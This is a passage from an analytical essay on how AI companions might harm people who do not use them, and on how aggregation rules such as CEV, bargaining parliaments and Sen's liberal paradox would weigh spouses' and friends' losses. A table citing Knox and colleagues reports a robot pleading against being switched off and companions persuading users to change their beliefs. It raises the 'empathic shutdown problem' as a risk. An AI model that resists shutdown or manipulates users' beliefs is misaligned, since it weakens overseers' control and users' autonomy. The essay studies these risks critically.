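| Social groups in the village | 179 | 6.8% fewer |
| Group meetings attended per adult in three months | 11 | 11% fewer |
| People who trust "people in general" | 25% | 3.6 points lower |
| People who trust others in their village | 52% | 5.3 points lower |
| People who trust their neighbours | 71% | 1.2 points lower (not significant) |
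| People who trust the president | 53% | 3.3 points lower |

If a meeting lasts two hours, attendance fell by less than two minutes a day per adult. So most of the extra watching and listening replaced something other than meetings, yet 12 of the 179 groups were missing. Thresholds could explain how such a small change in people's time closed these groups, though Olken did not test for them.

Savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot at every meeting and take turns collecting it, declined more than most groups. For each extra television channel, about 14% fewer groups ran one. The payments at each meeting stayed the same, so villagers saved less in this way overall. A woman whose club closed lost a useful way to save, even if she never watched television.

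Villagers also seemed to visit one another less where television reception was better, and the fall was largest for visits to and from households without a television. Olken suggests that people with televisions increasingly stayed at home instead of calling on neighbours who had none. If so, those neighbours lost company because of a product they did not own, much as people left for artificial partners do. But Olken mentions this only in a footnote, and the fall in visits was not statistically significant in all of his analyses.

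The fall in trust is weaker support for Putnam's account than it first seems. Trust in neighbours, whom villagers met most often, hardly changed, while trust in the president, whom they did not know through their savings clubs, fell by 3.3 points. The content of the programmes may have changed people's opinions directly. An artificial partner could do that too, for instance by agreeing with every complaint Adam makes about other people, but it would affect non-users only if Adam then treated them worse or passed his suspicions on.

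Putnam also thought that villages with fewer groups would be worse run. All the villages were building roads with public money, and Olken had engineers dig samples out of the finished roads to estimate what each had really cost. With each extra television channel, about 3% fewer people came to the meetings that supervised the work, but just as many spoke. No more money went missing, and on most measures slightly less did. A community can apparently lose some of its participants without being governed worse, perhaps because those who stop coming were not doing much. This gives little reassurance about a town where nearly everyone stops coming.

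### Broadband in Britain

Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, combined maps of Britain's telephone network with surveys that followed households from 1997 to 2017. Engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, when a house's distance from the local exchange didn't affect its calls. Decades later, that distance greatly affected internet speed, because the signal fades along copper wire.

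After broadband spread, people who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to their telephone exchange were 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations. The fall was 7.8% for groups such as volunteering associations and 5.1% for bodies such as political parties. The researchers estimate that this changed the participation of about 450,000 people. Living near an exchange was not associated with such a decline before fast internet arrived, which makes it more likely that broadband was the cause.

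Broadband had no significant effect on people's relationships with their friends. Carl and Dora have only limited reason to be reassured by this, because films and online shopping compete more with committee meetings than with close friends. An artificial partner offers conversation, sympathy and someone to confide in, which is much of what people want from friends, so it might do the most damage to friendships.

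An earlier, similar study in Germany found that the internet had no significant effect on social capital. Geraci and colleagues suggest this is because Germans used the internet more to keep in touch and take part in community affairs, while the British used it more for entertainment and shopping. They base this on a simple comparison of the two countries, so it is only a possible explanation. If it is right, the design of artificial partners could matter a great deal to other people. For example, Adam's trio might stay together if his artificial partner asked him how Thursday's rehearsal had gone.

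Neither the Javanese nor the British study shows how much non-users lost, because both measured everyone in a place together. Their figures combine people who chose to stay at home with those who went out and found fewer people around.

### Wishing that nobody had it

A product's popularity can harm people who do not use it, and may harm some of its users too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024) with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked the students to put a price on giving up the platform for four weeks under three conditions. The students knew their answers could lead to a real offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

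| Who gives up the platform | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, after all other participants at the university have had an offer to do so | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

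The amounts are smaller in the second row than in the first because a platform is less useful when fewer friends are on it. They change sign in the third row. The average student wanted to keep the platform as long as others had it, but would have paid to have it removed for everyone. Among those who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

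Non-users wanted TikTok gone even more than users did. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of non-users would have paid something for this, and that including non-users raises the average payment from $24 to $43. If that average pools the 371 users and 336 non-users, the non-users alone would have paid about $64 each. This is a direct measure of how much a product harms people who do not use it, and nobody has yet produced one for artificial partners.

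A comparison group still placed a high value on map apps when everyone would lose them, so the students were not just objecting to phones. But only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused may have liked the platforms more. The researchers said they would switch off accounts across a university only if they could recruit two thirds of its students, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. The differences between the rows are therefore more trustworthy than the exact amounts.

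Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. A person is in one if she is better off using a product than going without it while others use it, but would be better off still if it did not exist. Artificial partners could create such a trap. Suppose Dora's social life is worth 8 to her while her friends are around, and an artificial partner would be worth 5 in its place, so she does not want one. Then Adam and others who prefer artificial partners leave, her social life falls to 2, and she gets one too. She gains 3 from the switch and is a satisfied customer. But she is 3 worse off than if nobody could buy one, and her retreat leaves Carl with even less company.

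A superintelligence could therefore not tell whether its offer had been good for people by counting how many accepted it.

The comparison with social media is also imperfect, because a student who is left out because she isn't on Instagram can rejoin her friends by opening an account. Dora's friends no longer spend time together anywhere, so getting an artificial partner of her own makes her less lonely but doesn't bring any of them back.

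The student's fear of missing out may be partly a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge, and she might feel better if she learned how little she was missing, whereas Dora is not mistaken about her empty evenings. But an artificial partner doesn't get better as more people use one, so its popularity alone gives people no reason to get one. It becomes more attractive only when human company has become noticeably worse. While users are few, or had little contact with others to begin with, most non-users should feel hardly any pressure to join them.

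Researchers could adapt the experiment by asking people what they would pay to have everyone they know stop using artificial partners for four weeks. Most people today would probably offer very little. The spouses and close friends of heavy users might offer much more, and their answers would help show how much standing is worth to them.

### Wider harms to society

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways AI companions might harm people who never use them. It presents most of these as hypotheses for others to test. Some parts rest on data, though usually about robots or chatbots in general, and the inferences about society as a whole rest on argument alone.

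| Possible harm | Evidence they cite | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| People protect AI companions at others' expense | In an experiment, people were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it fearfully objected to being turned off | Society might spend money and compassion on AI that humans or animals need, quarrel over AI rights, or fail to shut down a dangerous system |
| Companions change people's beliefs | In several experiments, language models were about as persuasive as humans | Affection for a companion would make it more persuasive still, and whoever controlled it could exploit that |
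| People have less influence on one another | Mostly anecdotes, including a journalist's week of letting ChatGPT make her decisions | Social norms might stop changing, and people might notice less of one another's suffering |

The robot experiment supports the first inference only weakly, because leaving a small robot switched on has no serious consequences, whereas refusing to shut down a system one believes to be dangerous could. Knox and colleagues call the second case the "empathic shutdown problem" and compare it to hiding a relative who has committed a crime. People sometimes hide relatives, so the worry is reasonable, but nobody knows how many would do the same for a chatbot.

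The third harm, and the most relevant to friendship, is that a person's withdrawal changes what their friends hear. Suppose Dora gets some of her opinions from Carl, who gets some of his from people she has never met. If Carl starts having half his conversations with an artificial partner, its views will reach Dora through him, even though she has never spoken to it. She will also hear less news of other people. A neighbour who needs a lift to the hospital usually gets one because somebody mentioned that she was ill, and people who talk mainly to machines have fewer chances to hear that.

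It is less clear that a general fall in human influence would be bad. People pass on kindness and news of illness, but also malicious gossip, prejudice and pressure to conform. Knox and colleagues class the fall as harmful only for its consequences. They also suggest that AI companions might make people both more alike, by steering everyone towards common choices, and more eccentric, by agreeing with whatever each person already believes. They doubt that these effects would cancel out. The two effects could occur in different people, but until someone measures them separately, almost any change in society would seem to confirm the theory.

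### Company given by choice

Withdrawal could also improve the company of the people who remain. If staying at home with an artificial partner is easy and pleasant, a person who comes to the club anyway must want to be there. Carl would have less reason to wonder whether Dora sees him only because she has nobody else.

Suppose three of the club's ten members come reluctantly, and each takes a point from every other member instead of adding one. Each of the seven willing members then gets six points from the other willing members and loses three, for a total of three. If the reluctant members retreat and the other seven can still meet, each gets six. But if the club needs eight people, each gets nothing. The willing members therefore gain from the retreat only if they can meet without the reluctant ones. Some reluctant members would also have grown to enjoy the club if they had kept coming,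 as people who start visiting a neighbour out of duty sometimes do.

Artificial partners might relieve friends who have taken on too much. A woman who is a very unhappy man's only confidant may begin to dread his calls. If he took some of his troubles to a machine that never gets tired, she might look forward to seeing him again. Knox and colleagues make a similar point about paid carers, who could save their sympathy for when it matters most. But he might also stop telling her when something is seriously wrong.

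The benefit may be greatest for people whom others neglect. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. They also describe ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older people video-call and message their relatives. Such a companion gives the relatives company too. Someone who has become less anxious or depressed may also be better able to return to a club, which would benefit the other members.

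The objection is that a machine can give other people an excuse to stay away. Suppose a son rings his mother every Sunday because she is lonely, and stops when an artificial companion has cheered her up. If she never much enjoyed the calls, both may be better off. If she wanted to hear from him in particular, the companion doesn't replace his calls, and she will find it harder to ask for them back now that she no longer seems lonely.

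## How different rules of aggregation count wishes about other people

Adam's retreat pleases him, hurts Beth, Carl and Dora, and offends some people who have never met him. To respect everyone's wishes, a superintelligence would need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. Reasonable rules lead to opposite decisions about Adam, mainly because they treat wishes about other people differently.

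### One departure in numbers

Suppose Adam gains 10 by leaving. Beth loses 8, Carl and Dora lose 2 each, and ten strangers who merely disapprove lose 0.5 each. The simplest rule is to add up the gains and losses and allow Adam to leave if the total is positive.

| What the AI counts | Adam | Beth | Carl and Dora | Strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +10 | −8 | −4 | −5 | −7 |
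| Everything except disapproval | +10 | −8 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Everything except disapproval, after compensating Beth for 5 of her 8 | +10 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +3 |
| Nobody else's wishes that involve Adam's life | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Adam should stay even under Dworkin's proposal to ignore disapproval, because Beth and his friends still lose more than he gains. The verdict changes only if the AI also ignores the loss of his company or makes up for enough of it.

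Disapproval matters more when more people hear about the case, because any number of people can disapprove of Adam, while only a few can lose his company. If a million television viewers each minded by 0.001, they would take 1,000 off the total, and Adam could hardly gain enough to outweigh that.

A rule can also count a wish at part of its strength. If the AI ignored disapproval and counted lost company at half its value, the total would be 10 − 4 − 2 = +4. Adam could go if lost company had any weight below five sixths. Someone might choose such a weight if they think that Beth's interest matters but that Adam has the stronger claim to decide how he lives.

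The +3 in the third row depends on who provides the compensation. If Adam provides it and loses 5 by doing so, his gain falls to 5 and the total is −2 again. Compensation raises the total only if Beth gains more from it than the provider loses. A superintelligence with plenty to spare could easily meet that condition, but it would also have to ask whether Beth could have had the same benefit if Adam stayed. She could have enjoyed a house by the sea with him, so giving her one is no reason for him to leave. Help with loneliness is different, because she needs it only if he leaves.

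### Comparing one person's loss with another's

All these totals assume Adam's 10 and Beth's 8 are on the same scale. If Beth plays down her feelings and all her losses are really twice as large, the +3 becomes zero.

An AI could try to put everyone on a common scale with a formula, such as one that stretches or shrinks each person's ratings of the possible outcomes until everyone's ratings have the same variance, a measure of spread around the average. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* shows how this can go badly wrong, using the hypothetical example of Bob, who thinks exactly one outcome is good and all the others are equally bad. Because his ratings are nearly all the same, the formula stretches them enormously, and he outvotes billions of people with ordinary tastes.

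A devoted spouse could gain some of the same power. Suppose Beth cares only whether Adam is at home. If he is at home in half the outcomes the AI considers, the formula gives her 2 units between his being home and his being away. If he is at home in only one outcome in 10,000, it gives her 100. Someone with wider interests might have about 4 units between their best and worst outcomes, so in the second case Beth would outvote about 25 such people. Her influence would depend on how many outcomes without Adam the AI listed, not on how much she misses him.

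It may be impossible to put a number on how much Beth's loss matters to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some of a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Beth might be unable to say how many good evenings with new friends would make up for losing the one person who remembers her father. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. A standard for suppliers of artificial partners could, for example, require them to consider spouses. Nobody would then have to put a figure on Beth's grief, though the negotiators would still have to decide roughly how much it mattered.

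### Easier to block than to create

The 2004 version of CEV depends on agreement, not on a sum of gains and losses. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

Yudkowsky thought a wish could be strong because of intense emotion or a settled philosophy, so its strength is not the same as the size of the person's loss. A preacher who has thought about marriage for forty years may lose nothing when Adam leaves and still object very strongly, so under CEV he might count for much more than 0.5. Opposition counts for less if it is "muddled", Yudkowsky's word for wishes that contradict themselves. Beth's objection would be muddled if she would be miserable without Adam but would despise him for staying only because an AI had stopped him from leaving.

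Yudkowsky added two rules in favour of caution. Blocking agreement should be easier than creating it, and keeping humanity out of a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering humanity into one. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying it. Similarly, if people's much wiser selves warned that people would regret leaving one another for artificial partners, the warning might count even if nobody today could follow the reasoning, but a recommendation to leave would need far more support.

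What these rules imply for retreat depends on what the AI would be doing.

| The AI's action | Agreement it needs | Who might block it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying ideal partners to everyone who asks | A great deal | Those left behind, and people who disapprove |
| Making everyone go on living among other people | A great deal | People who want artificial partners |
| Preventing a future in which nearly everyone lives alone with a machine | Less | People who want that future, if they object strongly enough |

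Whoever wants to keep things as they are has the advantage, because Beth and people like her may be able to block a proposal to supply the partners, and Adam and people like him may be able to block a ban on retreat.

Preventing is also hard to distinguish from steering in a single marriage. If Adam can live only with Beth or with his artificial partner, preventing one of these futures steers him into the other.

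One could settle this by asking what would happen if the AI did nothing. The AI would let companies keep selling artificial partners, as they already do, but it would not make far better ones without broad agreement. This is a fairly sensible compromise, though it would disappoint Adam if only a superintelligence could make the partner he wants. If companies would have made that partner themselves ten years later, the AI would have to decide whether doing nothing includes letting them make it.

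People may agree more easily on general rules than on a particular marriage such as Adam's, since most of them don't know him. Yudkowsky suggested that CEV might choose a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, instead of managing their lives in detail. One such rule might be that anyone may leave anyone. Beth might support it because she may want to leave someone herself one day, and still hate what it does to her marriage.

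Yudkowsky soon moved the rules about agreement out of the initial design. He worried that if the process began by requiring compromise, the requirement would be almost impossible to remove, because removing it would also take compromise. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the design completely. He now saw the rules mainly as features of a pleasant world that humanity might choose, and would include them at the start only if they did not make the design too hard to change. So Beth could not rely on being part of a blocking minority, because a large enough majority might abolish the power to block.

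### When leaving people alone favours one of them

The later account of CEV on Arbital has a simpler principle, which is to leave alone whatever people would not agree on, such as pizza toppings.

This is fair for toppings, because each person can order their own. But Beth's wish is like wanting to share a pizza with Adam, who wants to eat alone. The marriage can continue only if both of them stay, so if the AI doesn't intervene, Adam gets what he wants.

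There are good reasons to accept that result. One is that anyone enforcing the opposite result would need power over Adam. These reasons support giving people a right to leave, but they do not follow from the disagreement between Adam and Beth. The principle also gives Adam no claim on the AI's help, since an AI that leaves the matter alone neither takes away his artificial partner nor builds him a better one.

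### A parliament of delegates

Arbital also describes a way to combine volitions through bargaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a "parliamentary model" for a person who is unsure which ethical theory is true. Delegates for each theory bargain and vote in an imaginary parliament. In parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories, and each delegate can use most of its limited influence on the matters its person cares about most.

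This could reduce the weight of disapproval without a rule against counting it. Beth's delegate would use nearly all its influence on her marriage. A stranger's delegate would probably trade away the stranger's mild objection to Adam for something the stranger cared about more.

The parliament needs a starting point for its bargaining, because what people can demand depends on what happens if they don't agree. If that starting point were ordinary majority voting, a majority would have no need to bargain. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case in which 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the other 49% to suffer as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that beat every other in a head-to-head vote would make the 49% suffer. In ordinary politics, such a majority would usually hold back because persecuting half the population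 would risk a civil war, but a superintelligence on its side would remove that risk.

Bostrom's model avoids this by having the delegates bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote. If they fail to agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Even a small minority might win, so the majority has a reason to offer it something.

This random-dictator baseline is the source of the flaw Cederborg found, the extra power of people who want to harm others. Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He supposed that 1% of people really wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 to each person and nothing is worth 0, then the lottery is worth this much to everybody outside the 1%:

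0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to give the 1% all the resources in the universe in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky stressed that this works only for people who actually want the hell and are not bluffing. He agreed that the problem was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot it, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

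The flaw mattered less in Bostrom's original model because ethical theories rarely call for harming one another, whereas some people want to hurt others. It is also hard to fix. The delegates could consider only actions that make nobody worse off, but among billions of people every option, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. Letting Adam leave would make Beth worse off, and stopping him would make him worse off. Removing the lottery would protect everyone from a cruel 1%, but it would leave 49% of people with no protection from the other 51%.

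### Whether a possessive spouse gains the same power

Beth wants Adam home but would not hurt him. A possessive Beth might want to lock him in the house. Suppose Beth and Adam bargain alone, and a coin toss determines who gets their way if they cannot agree.

| Outcome | Value to Adam | Value to the real Beth | Value to the possessive Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam leaves | +10 | −8 | −8 |
| Adam stays and can come and go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
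| Beth locks Adam in | −30 | −20 | +2 |

If Adam bargains with the real Beth, the coin gives him an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 5 on average. He will refuse simply to stay, so Beth will have to offer him something better. The possessive Beth would treat him worse, so if he bargains with her, the coin gives him an even chance of 10 or −30, worth −10 on average, and he would rather stay. The coin is worth −3 to her and having him at home is worth 0, so she would accept that too and get her husband back.

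So she gains the same kind of power in a negotiation between two people, but she would gain almost none in a parliament of eight billion, because her chance of becoming dictator would be one in eight billion. Even if many spouses were equally possessive, each would want to lock up only their own partner, so Adam would have nothing to fear from the others.

The danger returns if people want to stop all spouses from leaving, not just their own. Suppose a movement wants to lock up every spouse who tries to leave, and everyone else would let those spouses go. By the figures in the table, Adam would do better to give up his freedom to leave once the movement included more than a quarter of humanity. If the movement wanted to impose a punishment worth −1,000 to him, about 1% of humanity would be enough. A single jealous wife is therefore much less of a threat to Adam than a movement that would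 punish him severely for leaving.

In Arbital's account of CEV, the AI would recalculate humanity's combined volition if the people who helped build the AI would, on reflection, find the first result too horrible to carry out. The second calculation would leave out any part of a person that, given unchecked power, would not care about other people's wishes or welfare. The possessive Beth would probably lose influence, while the real Beth would keep hers. Adam might lose influence too, if he would leave without considering Beth at all.

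Another solution is to change the baseline, for example to one where everyone is safe from interference if the talks fail. The possessive Beth could then bargain only with what she could offer Adam. The same would be true of the real Beth, since Adam could leave if they did not agree. Choosing a baseline therefore decides much of the dispute before the bargaining starts.

### Angelina, Edwin and the judge

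In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule can always give people control over their own lives and also do whatever they unanimously want. His proof uses an extremely weak idea of liberty, which covers matters such as whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly. Sen thought such choices should be up to that person even if a "nosey" majority disagreed.

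Amartya Sen's theorem concerns three conditions on a rule for combining people's preferences. The rule must work whatever those preferences are. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank it higher (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have at least one pair of options whose ranking their own preference decides. No rule can meet all three conditions and always leave an option that no other option beats.

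In *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1974) illustrated the problem with characters from Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Trial by Jury*. (This Edwin is not the man who courted Grace.) Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would like both himself and Angelina to stay single, but he would rather marry her than see her marry the judge.

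| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina | She marries Edwin | She marries the judge | She and Edwin stay single |
| Edwin | He and Angelina stay single | He marries Angelina | She marries the judge |
| The judge | Angelina marries Edwin | He marries Angelina | Angelina and Edwin stay single |

Edwin has a right not to marry, so Angelina staying single ranks above her marrying Edwin. Angelina has a right to marry a willing judge, so her marrying the judge ranks above her staying single. But all three people prefer her marrying Edwin to her marrying the judge, so marrying Edwin ranks above marrying the judge. Each outcome loses to one of the others, so the rule's ranking is circular.

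The same cycle could arise with Adam and Beth. Suppose that if Adam left, Beth could eventually marry Carl. Adam would most like to have his artificial partner while Beth stays alone, but he would rather stay with her than see her with Carl. Beth would most like to be with Adam, then Carl, then nobody. The cycle comes from combining Adam's right to leave, Beth's right to remarry, and their shared preference for staying together over her marrying Carl.

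The cycle arises only if Adam is jealous. If he would be happy for Beth to marry Carl, he and Beth no longer both prefer their own marriage to that outcome, and the cycle disappears. Adam's right to leave and Beth's right to remarry are then compatible. Beth still loses her husband, but the rule can give a definite answer.

### Ways out of the circle

Gibbard's solution was to let a right lapse when using it would backfire on its holder. If Edwin insists on staying single, Angelina will use her right to marry the judge, which Edwin would like even less than marrying her. His right to stay single therefore lapses, and he marries her. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, notes that Gibbard's system of rights is consistent with the Pareto principle. Gardner (1980), in *Game-Theoretic Remarks on Gibbard's Libertarian Social Choice Functions*, argues that exactly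 one of the rules that satisfy Gibbard's version of liberty deserves a libertarian's approval.

The waiver gives a jealous Adam a reason to stay, but it doesn't help Beth in the ordinary case, where Adam prefers his new life whatever she does afterwards. Using his right to leave then doesn't make him worse off. Beth might reply that he waived that right when he married her. That waiver would rest on a promise, unlike Gibbard's, and modern divorce law mostly lets people take such a promise back.

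Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles (2004), in *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism*, kept the adding up but gave no weight to any benefit a person gets by violating someone else's right. They supposed that Angelina's three outcomes, from best to worst, were worth 10, 5 and 0 to her, and that Edwin's were worth 10, 5 and 0 to him. (They left out the judge's preferences.)

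| Outcomes available | What the rule ignores | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| She marries Edwin, or both stay single | Angelina's 10 from forcing Edwin to marry | Both stay single |
| She marries the judge, or both stay single | Edwin's 10 from stopping her marriage | She marries the judge |
| She marries Edwin, or she marries the judge | Nothing | She marries Edwin |
| All three | Nothing, if she marries Edwin | She marries Edwin |

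The circle appears only when the rule compares two outcomes at a time. When all three outcomes are possible, Edwin sees that Angelina will otherwise marry the judge, so he proposes, and she accepts freely. Arbital similarly suggests that if a person prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, one could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks.

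The marriage is still unattractive, since in the operetta Edwin warns the court that he would beat Angelina whenever he was drunk. Barrett and colleagues mention Julian Blau's alternative solution, which would let society refuse to recognise the couple's right to marry because Edwin's reason is unethical. Angelina would then marry the judge. This would thwart Edwin's spite, but Angelina would lose her first choice because of his bad motive.

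This method shows how to combine rights with adding up, but someone must first decide what rights people have, which is difficult in the case of Adam and Beth. If Adam has a right to leave, whatever Beth would gain by keeping him at home by force doesn't count. If marriage instead gave her a right to his company, his 10 wouldn't count.

Nozick proposed that a right lets a person fix some feature of the world, such as whether they marry, rather than determining how society ranks outcomes. Society then chooses only among what remains. Suzumura, in a survey of the debate, credits this idea with inspiring later theories that treat rights as the moves people may make in a game. The circle disappears because nobody has to rank the three outcomes for society. But people who use their rights can still end up with an outcome that none of them wanted.

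### When two friends both retreat

Carl and Dora could end up like this without any jealousy or disapproval. Suppose each can keep up the friendship or retreat to an artificial partner. If only one retreats, that person has the artificial partner and can still call the other in a bad week, while the friend who stays has little company.

| | Dora stays | Dora retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Carl stays | Carl 8, Dora 8 | Carl 2, Dora 9 |
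| Carl retreats | Carl 9, Dora 2 | Carl 5, Dora 5 |

Each is better off retreating whatever the other does, so both retreat and get 5, though both would have preferred 8. If each has a right to decide about their own retreat, an AI cannot protect both rights in every comparison and also always prefer what they both prefer. This is Sen's problem again, and this version is closer than the story of Edwin and his spite to how large numbers of people might lose one another's company.

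A rule that leaves out disapproval does not help here, because there is none. A stricter rule that left out every wish about how someone else lives would make things worse. It would exclude Carl's and Dora's wishes for each other's company and let them drift into an outcome they both regret.

Gibbard's waiver works much better here. If Carl used his right to be the only one who retreats, Dora would retreat too and leave him with 5 instead of 8, so his right lapses. Hers lapses for the same reason. In ordinary life, they could get the same result by promising to meet every Thursday, and an AI could help by reminding them or by arranging similar promises among larger groups. Such promises restrict only people who want to make them. They could not keep the trio together if Adam preferred his artificial partner even with both friends around.

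### Laundering preferences

Another approach is to filter people's preferences before combining them. "Laundering Preferences", an essay reprinted in Goodin's *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), defends this approach instead of relying only on rights to block bad results. Goodin argued that filtering can respect people, because they often have preferences about their own preferences. Beth may want Adam to suffer and also wish she did not want that. People also tend to drop spiteful reasons when they have to defend their views in public. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice and Cederborg's rule about preferences concerning Steve are both filters of this kind, though they rest on different arguments.

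Laundering works well in Edwin's case. Without his wish to keep Angelina from the judge, he has no reason to marry her, so she and the judge can marry. Laundering also removes much of the possessive Beth's power if, before the bargaining begins, the AI ignores her wish to lock Adam in.

But if a person's freedom depends on laundering, it lasts only as long as the filter removes every wish that threatens it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom also faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that restricting which preferences count does not easily resolve it. Adam would have reason to want a firm right to leave, so that his freedom did not depend on how well the AI had judged Beth's motives.

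The deeper difficulty is that Beth's main wish involves no disapproval, malice or jealousy. She wants her husband's company, and Carl and Dora want their friend's. The total in the original example is therefore still −2 after the AI removes those motives. If Adam may leave anyway, it is because he has a right to leave or because the AI gives his claim on his own life more weight than their wishes.

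Goodin's general view of utilitarianism suggests how such a right could be compatible with counting everybody's losses. He defends utilitarianism mainly as a guide for public officials and thinks it guides private life badly, because people there need room for affection and settled rules of conduct. So Adam need not add up points before he ends his marriage. A superintelligence that could offer ideal partners to eight billion people is much more like an official than like Adam, so it should take account of the losses to people like Beth when it decides what to offer, even if it then lets every Adam choose for himself.

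## Would these wishes survive extrapolation?

CEV aggregates what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what Beth, Carl and Dora want now. Better information might remove some objections to artificial partners and strengthen others. Adam's wish to leave must be extrapolated too.

### What people say now

*Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 39 for the Institute for Family Studies. Among those neither married nor living with a partner, 7% were open to an AI romantic partner, 22% were unsure or had mixed feelings, and 71% were uncomfortable or opposed. Opposition rose with income, from 64% of those earning less than $40,000 to more than 80% of those earning at least $100,000.

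The survey asked how people felt "personally" about having such a partner themselves, so a negative answer is mostly a wish about the respondent's own life. The 71% combines two negative answers. One was "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", which Edwin could choose without objecting to what Grace does. The other was opposition for ethical or social reasons, which could extend to other people's partners.

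The Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and campaigns for laws on technology, overstates what the answers show. Its *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them* says that 74% of "young Americans" are uncomfortable with AI romance or find it unethical, and urges opponents of its commercial use to speak up. The 74% refers to unpartnered adults aged 18 to 27, and the question was not about what companies may sell. Still, the sponsor's outlook doesn't make the answers wrong, and newer polls by other organisations had similar results.

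These surveys include YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) and Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026). Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* covers what people would accept from a partner. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked about what companies may offer.

| Question | Answer | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
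| How do you feel about having an AI romantic partner? | 71% uncomfortable or opposed | Unpartnered Americans aged 18–39, 2024 | Wang and Toscano |
| Could you ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot? | 78% definitely not | US adult citizens, April 2026 | YouGov |
| How likely are you to consider AI as a romantic partner? | 92% unlikely | US adults, May 2026 | Verasight |
| Does flirting with AI count as cheating? | 24% yes | US adults, July 2026 | Talker Research |
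| May companies offer chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships? | 61% unacceptable | Registered voters, February 2026 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

Only the last row is directly about what other people should be allowed to have, and some of those voters may have been thinking of children. YouGov (2025) put its question to 5,484 adults six months earlier, and the figure was 81% instead of 78%, a difference small enough to be chance.

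The Institute says the split by income arises because marriage has become fragile in poorer communities. It also reports that people open to AI lovers are three times as likely as others to be completely dissatisfied with life. If the explanation is right, many people who would accept an artificial partner would prefer a human one but don't expect to find one. Extrapolation could give them full knowledge of both kinds of partner, but it would not improve their chances of finding a human one. Their wishes would still depend on whether the AI could introduce them to anyone.

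### What self-knowledge would do to objections

Arbital gives an example of how self-knowledge can end a wish. A man wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes his motives are good. If he could see a printout of all his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. He would do so only because he thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law, so a man who was proud of his bitterness would still want the ban. Whether the wishes of Beth and the others would survive therefore depends on what emotions their printouts would show and whether they would endorse those emotions as reasons.

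Many of the strangers who disapprove of Adam probably feel disgust, which has often been a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. If the strangers knew Adam's life in detail, they would probably find it rather dull, and much of their disgust would fade. Some of them may also believe that people who live with machines treat other people worse. That belief could survive extrapolation, but it is a factual claim the AI could check.

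Carl is often lonely, and he may envy Adam's easy happiness and wish that Adam did not have it. Few people admire their own envy, so this wish would probably be among the first to disappear under extrapolation. Carl would still be lonely, though, and want company.

Possessiveness is harder to predict, because people disown some forms of it but defend others. If Beth's printout showed that she wanted Adam home mainly so that nobody else could have him, she might be ashamed. But many couples promise to be faithful and mean it. Talker Research found that 36% of Gen Z Americans consider getting romantic with AI a dealbreaker in a relationship. That attitude could easily survive reflection, because it only sets the terms on which someone is willing to stay. Beth could leave Adam if he broke those terms, but they wouldn't entitle her to keep him.

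Her concern for Adam depends on facts that the AI would know. She would worry more if she learned that he will end up ill and friendless, and she could stop worrying if she learned that he will thrive. Her reaction would also show whether concern was her real motive. If she were disappointed to learn that he will thrive, she would be in the same position as the man who objected to green shoes.

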